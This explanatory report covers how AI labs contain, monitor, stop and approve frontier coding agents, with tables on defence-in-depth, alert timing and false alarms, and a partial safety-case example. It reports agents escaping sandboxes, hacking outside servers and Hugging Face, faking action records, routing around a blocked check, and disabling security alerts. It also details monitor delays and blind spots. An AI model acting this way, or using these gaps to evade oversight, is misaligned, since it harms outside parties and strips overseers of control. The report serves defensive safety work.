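Outsiders have confirmed little of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

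### Anthropic's and Nvidia's measures

Anthropic had to fix a different failure, because its July incidents began with an open connection in an outside evaluator's test environment. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment.

Anthropic moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and had unreleased models attack its virtual machines. It also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests. In tests that used Anthropic's own sandbox software, the monitors found no case of a model breaking through it to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find various configuration mistakes that models had exploited, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

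Much of Anthropic's other security work predates July. In early April it began a company-wide effort that eventually moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and retired shared internal services. OpenAI listed very similar measures in August, after an attack. Anthropic says its own effort missed evaluations, especially those that outsiders ran for it.

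Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules, which it says it also follows. Under these rules, cyber tests run by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the service through which the tester uses the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. The tester checks this setup before every evaluation. Before the runs begin, the tester also has the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

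Testers should also make sure the task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around it, as OpenAI's did in July. They should write limits as instructions, not as descriptions of the setup. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, but a model told it has no internet access may conclude that the real websites it encounters are part of the exercise.

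These measures were not enough. In October, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations after a wider review found that Claude models had exploited flaws in real websites, including some run by government agencies. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes a case in which a university's online analysis tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness and ran commands on the university's server. Anthropic dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. It said that its new blocking tools had stopped all the reported cases in tests. Passing that test is a minimum standard, since the company already knew what those cases looked like.

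On 28 September, the chipmaker Nvidia presented its Open Agent Safety Platform, which The Indian Express describes as a full-stack, open-source platform with security layers that should keep agents inside their sandboxes. Any developer could adopt it, whereas the protections OpenAI and Anthropic have described are for their own systems. Outsiders can also inspect its code for flaws. Neither advantage shows that the platform would contain a frontier model, and if many companies relied on it, one flaw could compromise all their sandboxes at once.

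### Defence in depth in numbers

OpenAI calls its approach defence in depth, meaning that if one layer fails, others prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alert. An extra layer adds more protection if it fails for different reasons from the others.

Suppose that each of two layers fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of attempts, or once in 10,000. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for shared causes. The model divides the failures of each layer into a fraction β that strikes all the layers together and a remainder that strikes each layer separately. If p is the failure rate of one layer, the probability that both fail is

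βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If a tenth of failures share a cause, β is 0.1 and the formula gives 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about one in 925. The two layers then fail together almost 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of these joint failures.

The table extends the calculation to a third layer and to a smaller shared fraction. Each layer again fails once in 100 attempts.

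| Number of layers | No shared causes | 1% of failures share a cause | 10% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 5,050 | About 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 9,900 | About 1 in 999 |

If a tenth of failures are common to all the layers, adding a third layer barely reduces the chance that all of them fail. Cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth reduces that chance much more, even with only two layers. A company that counts its layers without checking what they have in common can therefore badly misjudge its risk.

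Shared causes of failure are easy to find in real systems. The July package store linked separate sandboxes and also connected them to the internet, so its failure broke two barriers at once. Widely used software can also be a shared cause. During the red-teaming, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in the data compression tool Brotli that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Several popular web programs use Brotli, including Node.js, which runs applications, and Envoy, which directs network traffic. If a company used Node.js inside its sandbox and Envoy at the boundary, the same flaw might affect both. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone recognised it as a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time, so users who installed every official update still had the flaw.

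A company can lower β by using different software in each layer, giving the layers separate administrators, and ensuring that no credential opens more than one layer. It should also test the layers both separately and together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in a report on safeguards that testing each control separately helps locate weak components, while testing them together can reveal vulnerabilities in how components interact, even when each works correctly alone.

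The failure rates in this example are invented, and the probability model fits a machine part better than an AI agent. It treats each attempt as independent, as if a valve stuck at random once in 100 times, but a software flaw is present every time. An agent that finds one can use it again and tell others, as agents did on the July message board. After the first success, the failure rate may be close to 100% until somebody repairs the flaw, so even one in 925 could be too optimistic.

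### Isolation when employees need a connected model

After the July attack, some security experts called for much stricter separation. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that such tests belong in an environment "completely air-gapped away from the internet". Ji told Gold that this might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug into the network there. She also wanted companies to be able to manually switch off a model's network access during risky tests.

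Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler argues in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* that air-gapping would require research teams to live near data centres around the world, and he doubts that the added security would justify this. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer added in September that training uses many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. The engineer still considered the problem tractable.

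OpenAI's October design cuts training off from the internet through software and network rules, so researchers can still work remotely. The compromise is that someone can misconfigure those rules much more easily than they can accidentally connect a physically isolated network.

The compromise works for training because nobody needs the agent's results outside the sandbox, but an employee using a coding agent does need them. The agent also needs the current private code, recent documentation and perhaps a colleague's messages, and each of these requires an opening in the sandbox. OpenAI says that it relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system as a model gains broader access. So the company depends most on the model's good behaviour when the model can reach the company's most sensitive systems. OpenAI's September guidelines on containment cover only reinforcement learning,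 not internal deployment.

Sandbox requirements for internal use could not include complete isolation, but they could start from Anthropic's rules for outside testers, particularly the rules to check the setup before each run and store keys outside the sandbox. The coding agent's credentials could let it propose changes to one code repository but not approve them, and could expire when the task ends. A separate program could hold the keys and attach them to permitted requests, so the agent never has a key to copy or share.

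The requirement could also limit the agent to a list of allowed destinations, such as the repository and a few documentation sites. Permission to read a site should not include permission to submit forms or upload files there. The list protects outsiders only if the listed services are secure, and the package store was also a permitted destination. The requirement would therefore have to cover every shared service on the list and ban uploads wherever agents don't need them. Anthropic's October review also found that models had got around limits built into their web tools, so the network should enforce the list independently of those tools.

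Using separate environments for different tasks would further reduce the damage an agent could do. One agent could search the web without access to company code, while another edited the code without access to the web. An employee or a simple program would pass text between them. An agent that disobeyed its instructions would then have either the company's code or a route to the internet, and could get both only if another safeguard failed. This setup is slower than giving one agent all the access, and a misleading web page could still influence the coding agent through the text it receives.

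Employees will ask for exceptions, and many will have good reasons. A rule could require a named person to approve each exception, give it an expiry date, and have the company's strongest current model test the new opening before anyone uses it. None of this would stop the coding agent from damaging the code it has permission to change.

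## Monitoring and stopping models that employees use

A sandbox cannot distinguish useful code changes from harmful ones, so once a model has broad access, the company has to monitor what the model does and be able to stop it quickly.

OpenAI employees can connect an internal model to the live internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. The company then monitors the model in real time, mainly for attempts to get round security limits or send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations. Monitoring also matters during training, but a strict sandbox may still contain the agent if the monitor misses such an attempt. An employee's agent has fewer barriers around it, so a missed attempt is more likely to cause harm.

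### Approval before an action

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox by default and asks the user before doing anything outside it, such as connecting to a network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the constant questions frustrated users, and some switched to a mode with no enforced limits. OpenAI added another mode, in which a separate agent approves or denies each action at the sandbox boundary. By the end of April 2026, most use of the Codex desktop app within the company was in this review mode.

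Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user answered three questions instead of 720. The benefit depends on whether the 713 approvals were right, and Trębacz and colleagues claim only that the reviewer catches "many of the actions humans would want stopped".

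An agent that works for hours can also do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI saw this in the long-running model that posted to GitHub. In another task, after a check blocked one of the model's actions, the model reached the same result through steps the check did not recognise. Before letting staff use the model again, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. But the user, who most wants the task finished, may dismiss a real alarm, and a malicious employee would ignore it deliberately.

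### The path of an alert

OpenAI also has a company-wide monitoring system that does not leave the decision to the user. It runs light checks on a lot of activity and more intensive checks on whatever looks suspicious. For example, the coding agent might find a colleague's password and use it to open a server unrelated to its task.

The check that uses the least compute is an activation probe, a small classifier that looks for worrying patterns in the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each token. OpenAI tunes the probes to miss as little as possible, which causes many false alarms. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, employees' Codex sessions and the most advanced reinforcement learning runs skip this stage and go straight to a stricter one.

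For other traffic, OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also forwards a random 5% of the activity they did not flag. A single violation that the probes miss has a 5% chance of reaching the next stage. If the probes miss the same behaviour n times and each case is sampled independently, the chance that at least one is forwarded is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 51% for 14 cases and 90% for 45. Random sampling is therefore useful mainly for discovering recurring problems, since it would probably miss a rare one.

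A reviewer model reads the coding agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use whenever the agent finishes a turn or condenses its earlier work to make room for more. Because a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

If the reviewer finds the borrowed password suspicious, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the full transcript, including parts the coding agent has since summarised, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI has separate security and alignment investigators. The security investigators look for incidents that need intervention, and the alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying. On sensitive workloads, another automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. The logs don't depend on the agent's own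 account, which matters because the agents in the July attack had experimented with faking records of their actions.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to safety, security and research staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, on-call staff looked at an alert about the compromised package service and let the test continue.

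When OpenAI announced these requirements in August, they covered reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. They also covered every use of Astra with tools, which would include an employee's Astra agent. The announcement did not apply them to employees' use of other models.

### Coverage and cost

Before July, OpenAI monitored its riskier internal deployments and its frontier reinforcement learning. AiNews describes an early version of the system that used GPT-5.4 to monitor other agents. But OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for the internal cybersecurity tests in which the attack on Hugging Face began. The table shows how far OpenAI has extended its monitoring since.

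| Date (2026) | What OpenAI said it monitored |
|---|---|
| Before the July attack | High-risk internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, but not the cybersecurity tests involved in the attack |
| August | Also all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and all use of Astra with tools |
| 29 October | Every reinforcement learning run and test of models at least as capable as Astra, all internal Codex traffic, and most work by models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking |
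| 18 November | All internal deployments that use tools, and most other internal and external deployments of frontier models |

The October scope comes from The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, and the November scope from OpenAI itself. The stated November scope closes the gap for employee use, but outsiders have examined only the older system. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report spending three weeks of METR and Redwood's pilot review estimating how much agent activity that system covered and whether agents could disable it. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) notes that METR did not establish the coverage of the expanded system.

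To monitor everything, a company must also know everything it is running, and in late July OpenAI had overlooked a running checkpoint.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If a set of agents needs 100 processors, the monitors need about 20 more, though the amount varies with the type of work. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that this is not 20% of the company's processors, budget or researchers, as some readers had assumed. The estimate dates from August, and OpenAI has since extended the system to many more kinds of work.

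### Control Room

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that cuts off a job's access to the model. A stop button inside each job would be unreliable because the company's researchers write and frequently change the code for their own jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room works.

When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also have a link to an approved safety case. The job includes its identifier in every request it sends to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine produces output only after confirming with Control Room that the job still has permission. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier and an order to terminate, and the engine then rejects all further requests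 from that job.

The refusal takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the system receives too many requests to check each one afresh. It stores recent permissions for a short time, so an engine can act on a permission that Control Room has just withdrawn. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* emphasises that the 35 seconds start when the order to stop arrives. They therefore exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. The rest of the job may also keep running without the model. For example, if the agent has already started a program that deletes files, cutting off the agent does not stop the program. Responders still have to shut down the machine or block its network connection.

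If Control Room fails, the engines reject every request until it is working again, so an agent that crashed it would cut itself off. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI introduced this shutdown rule for frontier research first and planned to extend it to other research within days. The rule also means that an ordinary outage stops research across the company, which gives engineers a motive to bypass Control Room. OpenAI says it continually checks for models running outside the system.

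Control Room covers research jobs but probably not ordinary employee use. In its announcement, reproduced in Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026), OpenAI says Control Room connects "every research inference workload" and gives training, evaluation and data processing as examples. It does not mention employees' daily use of models. Raj adds that the separate infrastructure for outside customers has its own systems for taking a model down. An employee who launches an agent as a job on the research infrastructure should come under Control Room, but a normal Codex session may run elsewhere.

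For such a session, the documented controls are the reviewer that blocks individual actions, the session monitor OpenAI built for its long-running model, and withdrawing a model from all staff. None of these intervened in the two coding tasks, disclosed in October, in which agents weakened OpenAI's own alerts, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that no automatic system stopped either run. OpenAI announced Control Room afterwards, so the case does not show whether a similar run would be stopped today.

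### Tests of the monitors

To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of the July agents with the new monitors switched on. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the replay.

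Catching a known incident in a replay is weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next one. OpenAI had studied the July attack for months, so its engineers could adjust the monitors until they recognised it. The next incident may involve different tools, a different purpose and no message board. The company could get better evidence by keeping some incidents secret from the people who build the monitors and testing the monitors on those. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming among its methods. Audits are especially useful because they can find misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

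The replay also tested only the alert, not how an engineer would respond to it, especially when tired and working at night. OpenAI had warnings in June too, and its staff misjudged them. An earlier and clearer alert makes that mistake less likely but does not rule it out.

The escape of 20 September is better evidence, because the monitors had to detect something nobody had prepared them for. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still in progress. The agent ran for two and a half hours. If both accounts count from the escape, more than two hours passed between the start of the review and the shutdown, although the August rule gave staff 30 minutes to dismiss an alert or pause the run. One success is also weak evidence of the detection rate, because nobody can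 count the incidents the monitors missed.

Only one of the published tests directly concerned employee use. Before returning its long-running model to staff, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gave no numbers. It judged all the missed ones to be low severity. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, because the model may behave differently in a replay and OpenAI could not reconstruct the sessions exactly.

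The judgement of severity is also lenient. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out first. These cases did little damage partly because of luck and access controls. A monitor that misses such attempts would also miss them if they succeeded. OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

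### Which harms could be stopped in time

OpenAI's stated delays add up to a rough limit on what monitoring can prevent. Suppose the coding agent misbehaves just after a check, and OpenAI has already moved to checks every 30 minutes. The next check comes 30 minutes later, the alert takes another 30, staff use their full 30 minutes to decide, and the model stops 35 seconds after that:

30 min + 30 min + 30 min + 35 s = 90 min 35 s

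In a faster case, with the same timing as the September alert, the flag would come after 15 minutes and a person would look three minutes later. If that person ordered a stop immediately, the total would be 18 minutes 35 seconds. Both sums include Control Room's 35 seconds, so they describe a research job. They apply to an employee's session only if it has the same controls.

The table compares these totals with the time some harms take. It assumes that the monitor detects the first suspicious act. The figures for copying weights are for a hypothetical one-terabyte file.

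| Harm | Time it takes | Stopped after 18 min 35 s? | Stopped after 90 min 35 s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a password to an outside address | Seconds | No | No |
| Copying weights at 10 gigabits per second | About 13 minutes | No | No |
| Finding a way out and posting to GitHub, as OpenAI's model did | About an hour | Yes | No |
| Copying weights at 1 gigabit per second | About 2 hours 13 minutes | Yes, with about 14% copied | Yes, with about 68% copied |
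| Gaining wide control at Hugging Face after entering the first server | Just under 13 hours | Yes | Yes |

Monitoring after the fact can stop a long campaign such as the July attack. On 19 July, the 30-minute rule alone would have brought the first shutdowns forward by about five hours, most of the period when the agents made their deepest intrusion into OpenAI's systems.

Harms that take seconds can be stopped only by a check before the action, such as the reviewing agent in Codex or a network rule that blocks the destination, or by slowing the agent down. In the table, cutting outgoing traffic to a tenth of its speed makes it possible to stop the theft of the weights.

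The obvious way to shorten the delay is to stop jobs without waiting for a person to decide. The Insider reports that the monitor used during the training of OpenAI's frontier models can do this through Control Room. The delay is then the detection time plus 35 seconds, but every false alarm stops somebody's work.

### False alarms

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, one of which is a real violation. Its monitor catches that violation but also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless actions. This gives 999,999 × 0.001, or about 1,000 false alerts for one true one. In general, if p is the share of actions that are violations, s the share of violations the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

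sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose one in a million actions is a violation, and a monitor catches every violation but also flags 0.1% of harmless actions. Because violations are so rare, only about 0.1% of the monitor's alerts are real violations, and the other 99.9% are false alarms.

If a person needs ten minutes to review each alert, 1,000 alerts a day take about 167 hours of work, or seven people on duty around the clock. Almost every alert is false, so reviewers may start to dismiss alerts by habit. Stopping the agent automatically would avoid that problem but interrupt a lot of legitimate work. If each action has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm and a typical session has 100 actions, false alarms would stop about 9.5% of sessions (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

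The rates are invented, though they are not far from what OpenAI has described. The Codex snapshot's seven denials in 10,000 actions would be 700 in a million, though some of those denials were presumably correct. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have led to a stop.

This is why OpenAI puts investigating agents between the reviewer and its staff. If an investigator correctly dismisses 99% of the false alerts, ten remain, and a small team can examine ten alerts a day thoroughly. But the investigator may also dismiss the real alert. If the reviewer and the investigator each recognise 90% of real violations and their errors are independent, together they pass on only 81%. Their errors may not be independent, because both are AI models that read the agent's transcript, and a plausible excuse in it could mislead both. Comparing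 the transcript with network logs reduces that risk.

### Whether monitors will keep working

All these figures depend on violations leaving signs that a monitor can recognise. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Much of what investigators know about the July agents' motives comes from their chains of thought.

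Models can become harder to monitor as they change. Written reasoning has never been a complete record of how a model reaches an answer, and a more capable model may need to write less of it to do the same task. If training penalises a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning, the model may stop writing them down but keep the behaviour. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a study of how training and model architecture affect whether the chain of thought remains useful for oversight.

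In August, OpenAI said it was improving the models that score behaviour during training so that they detect and discourage unsafe actions. If those models use the same signs as the monitors, training could remove the signs that the monitors need. A company can reduce this risk by keeping some monitors out of training and checking whether their results start to differ from those of the others. OpenAI says it measures monitorability during training and before deployment, so it could also reduce a model's access when monitorability drops.

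Activation probes and network logs would become more important if models' written reasoning became less informative, because probes do not depend on what a model writes and logs record its network activity regardless of its reasons. Neither could fully replace written reasoning. OpenAI is still unsure how well its probes recognise unfamiliar misbehaviour, and a permitted connection may look the same in a log whether the agent's purpose was good or bad. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take long observation to detect.

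A monitoring system also has to be protected from the agents it watches. In October, agents at OpenAI turned off security alerts. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), OpenAI is assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. In at least one case, the agent may have misunderstood an instruction not to send Slack messages and applied it to security alerts too. Whatever the cause, a security team that receives no alerts can't tell whether they were disabled or there was nothing to report. Codex agents should therefore have no permission to change the monitoring system, and the system should raise an alarm when expected messages stop arriving.

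thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomes monitoring as one layer of defence but does not accept it as a medium- or long-term solution. If a model regularly tries to get round its restrictions, he argues, catching each attempt leaves the cause in place while the attempts become more skilful. OpenAI does use what its monitors find to change how it trains models, which answers part of the objection. It does not answer all of it, because the company can train away only the behaviour that it has noticed.

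## How a safety case supports a decision to deploy internally

Before a model moves from research to employee use, somebody has to judge that the sandbox, the monitors and the model's behaviour are together good enough. A safety case sets out the reasons for that judgement so that others can check them. *Safety Cases*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that the format can help show decision-makers that an AI system is safe.

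### The parts of a safety case

An aircraft engine is a simpler first example than an AI model. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that a bird strike on one engine will not bring down a plane.

The scope defines what the argument covers, in this case one engine design on one type of aircraft within stated flying conditions. The top claim is the conclusion the manufacturer wants to reach, here that a bird strike on a single engine won't cause a crash. Sub-claims break this into parts that engineers can examine, for example that the engine's casing will catch broken blades and that the plane can land on its remaining engine. The evidence for the casing might be measurements from tests in which engineers fire birds into a running engine. The manufacturer also has to explain why results from a test stand apply to an engine in flight.

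The argument also depends on assumptions, such as a maximum bird weight. If heavier geese settle near major airports, the argument fails, even though the engine has not changed and the tests were done correctly. A good case therefore lists its assumptions and the events that would reopen it. It also names the decision it supports, because evidence sufficient for a test flight may be too weak for a flight with passengers.

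A safety case argues that a system is safe enough to deploy, without proving that harm is impossible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains the principle in British safety regulation for deciding which risks are acceptable. An operator must keep each risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop reducing it only when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

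### From nuclear power to frontier AI

The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. The law has required offshore oil and gas operators to produce them since 1992, and other industries, including aerospace and carmaking, have also adopted them. By 2014, according to evidence that Feakins and colleagues cite, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. This type of diagram puts the main claim at the top, with lines leading down to the evidence, so a claim with nothing underneath it is easy to notice.

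In these industries engineers start the safety case with the first designs and revise it until they take the system out of service.

AI researchers adopted the idea in 2024. Buhl and colleagues noted that safety cases can inform decisions about internal deployment. They defined deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, which would include a coding agent that only employees use. In the same year Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. ASLs, or AI Safety Levels, are the tiers Anthropic uses to match safeguards to a model's capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute followed with templates, one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks and another for arguing that a developer's controls would contain the model.

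These theoretical documents showed what an argument could look like, but no company had to rely on them to approve or refuse a model. Since then, Google DeepMind has published a safety case for an actual model, and OpenAI has begun to require safety documentation for its own training runs.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI published its guidelines in late September 2026, while its most capable models were still on hold after the escape of 20 September. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that a frontier reinforcement learning run should continue only with structured safety documentation. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

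The first group of guidelines is technical. During training, people and agents should check the practice tasks for faults that would let a model score well by cheating, and automated graders should penalise models that try to exploit the test environment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also wants developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set thresholds at which this recognition blocks progress. Graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that the chain of thought stays useful to monitors.

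Developers should test containment by using checkpoints from the training run itself to attack their sandboxes. They should also store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. The Chinese financial journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that this rule extends to transcripts from internal deployment.

Monitors should miss as few known kinds of misbehaviour as possible. Staff should have a deadline for acknowledging each priority alert, and the run should pause automatically if they miss it. This rule helps when nobody reads an alert, but not when staff read it and misjudge it, as they did in June.

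The second group concerns the people who approve a run. Once the safety documentation is complete, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews.

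Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, should be able to read the documentation, and auditors should have enough access to verify it. If staff discover something that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, they should follow a prepared plan to pause every affected run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a company should be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model, such as to generate training data or grade other models, so that it can undo the effects.

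A third group of guidelines covers investigations after serious misbehaviour. Researchers should look for the cause by experiment, for example by removing one element of the training and checking whether the behaviour still develops. While they work, they should post regular updates inside the company, and employees should be able to request the original transcripts. OpenAI says companies should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and, once the investigation ends, publish their findings and their changes in practice.

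OpenAI says it is putting these recommendations into practice. But The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They therefore don't apply to an employee's coding agent, except for the rule on storing its transcripts.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it fully implemented the list. He would give vetoes to the board and to technical staff as well, so that the power to stop a run does not sit at one level of management. He would also count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. In his view the whole list would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

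### How companies approve internal use

In its account of 18 November, the main source on employee use, OpenAI describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards, and considers whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it will have access to.

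When reviewers approve a model for staff use, they give up much of the isolation it had during research, so they need stronger evidence about its behaviour than they did at that stage.

OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, "may" review these decisions and that the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees leadership's decisions. The group therefore has less power than the September guidelines give the head of safety, who can stop a training run alone.

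OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has the clearest written rule for internal deployment. OpenAI may approve a model for further development and internal use if the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, with a margin for error. It records why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate those reasons. This record resembles a safety case because it includes a conclusion, an argument and grounds for reopening the decision.

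However, the framework covers internal use only "in some cases", and only for risks from a model getting around oversight. It also deals with severe harm, such as an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or causes $1 billion in losses. Nobody has reported harm on that scale from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could therefore apply the framework correctly and still approve a model that later breaks into another company.

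In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asked developers what testing they required before broad internal deployment. OpenAI replied that models at its "Critical" level of capability, or likely to reach it, would need extra safeguards during development even if it never released the models. It said it had no such model. When asked which safeguards it required for internal use, it referred to the same answer. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, so the condition it had described in 2025 now applied to a model in development.

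The other answers varied widely. One company had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, while another said it required the same effort as for an external release. At one company, outside evaluators finished their tests before broad internal use. At another they had finished only some of them by then, and at a third they finished afterwards. All of these answers are self-reported and predate the incidents of 2026.

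Anthropic publishes risk reports, which METR has reviewed. A risk report can conclude that a risk is high and still be a good report, but a safety case fails if it does not establish its top claim.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, for AI research and development, and for misalignment. The company tests its models at regular intervals against lower alert thresholds. If a model stays below a threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the three categories leave out combinations, such as an employee misusing a model that is itself misaligned. Testing at intervals also requires the slowest part of a company's process to keep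 up with its fastest-improving model.

### A worked example

The hypothetical coding agent has finished training, and the company wants to give it to staff for three months. All figures in this example are invented except the monitoring delays, which come from OpenAI's stated limits.

The safety case covers one checkpoint with its exact instructions, tools and monitor settings. 200 engineers may use it on 40 code repositories for 13 weeks. The agent can propose code changes but cannot approve them. It can read 25 documentation sites through a company server, which holds any keys the agent needs and blocks all other addresses. A new checkpoint, tool, website or group of users requires a new review.

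The top claim is that the agent will not cause serious harm across networks during the 13 weeks. The company counts as serious any unauthorised entry into somebody else's system, any leak of working credentials, customer data or model weights, and any code change that disables customers' systems. This threshold is much lower than a billion dollars of harm, so the attack on Hugging Face would count.

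The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist make the decision. They can approve the plan, approve it with less access or refuse it, and a refusal by any one of them is final. The table sets out the argument they have to judge.

| Claim | Acceptable evidence | Assumption | Finding that withdraws approval |
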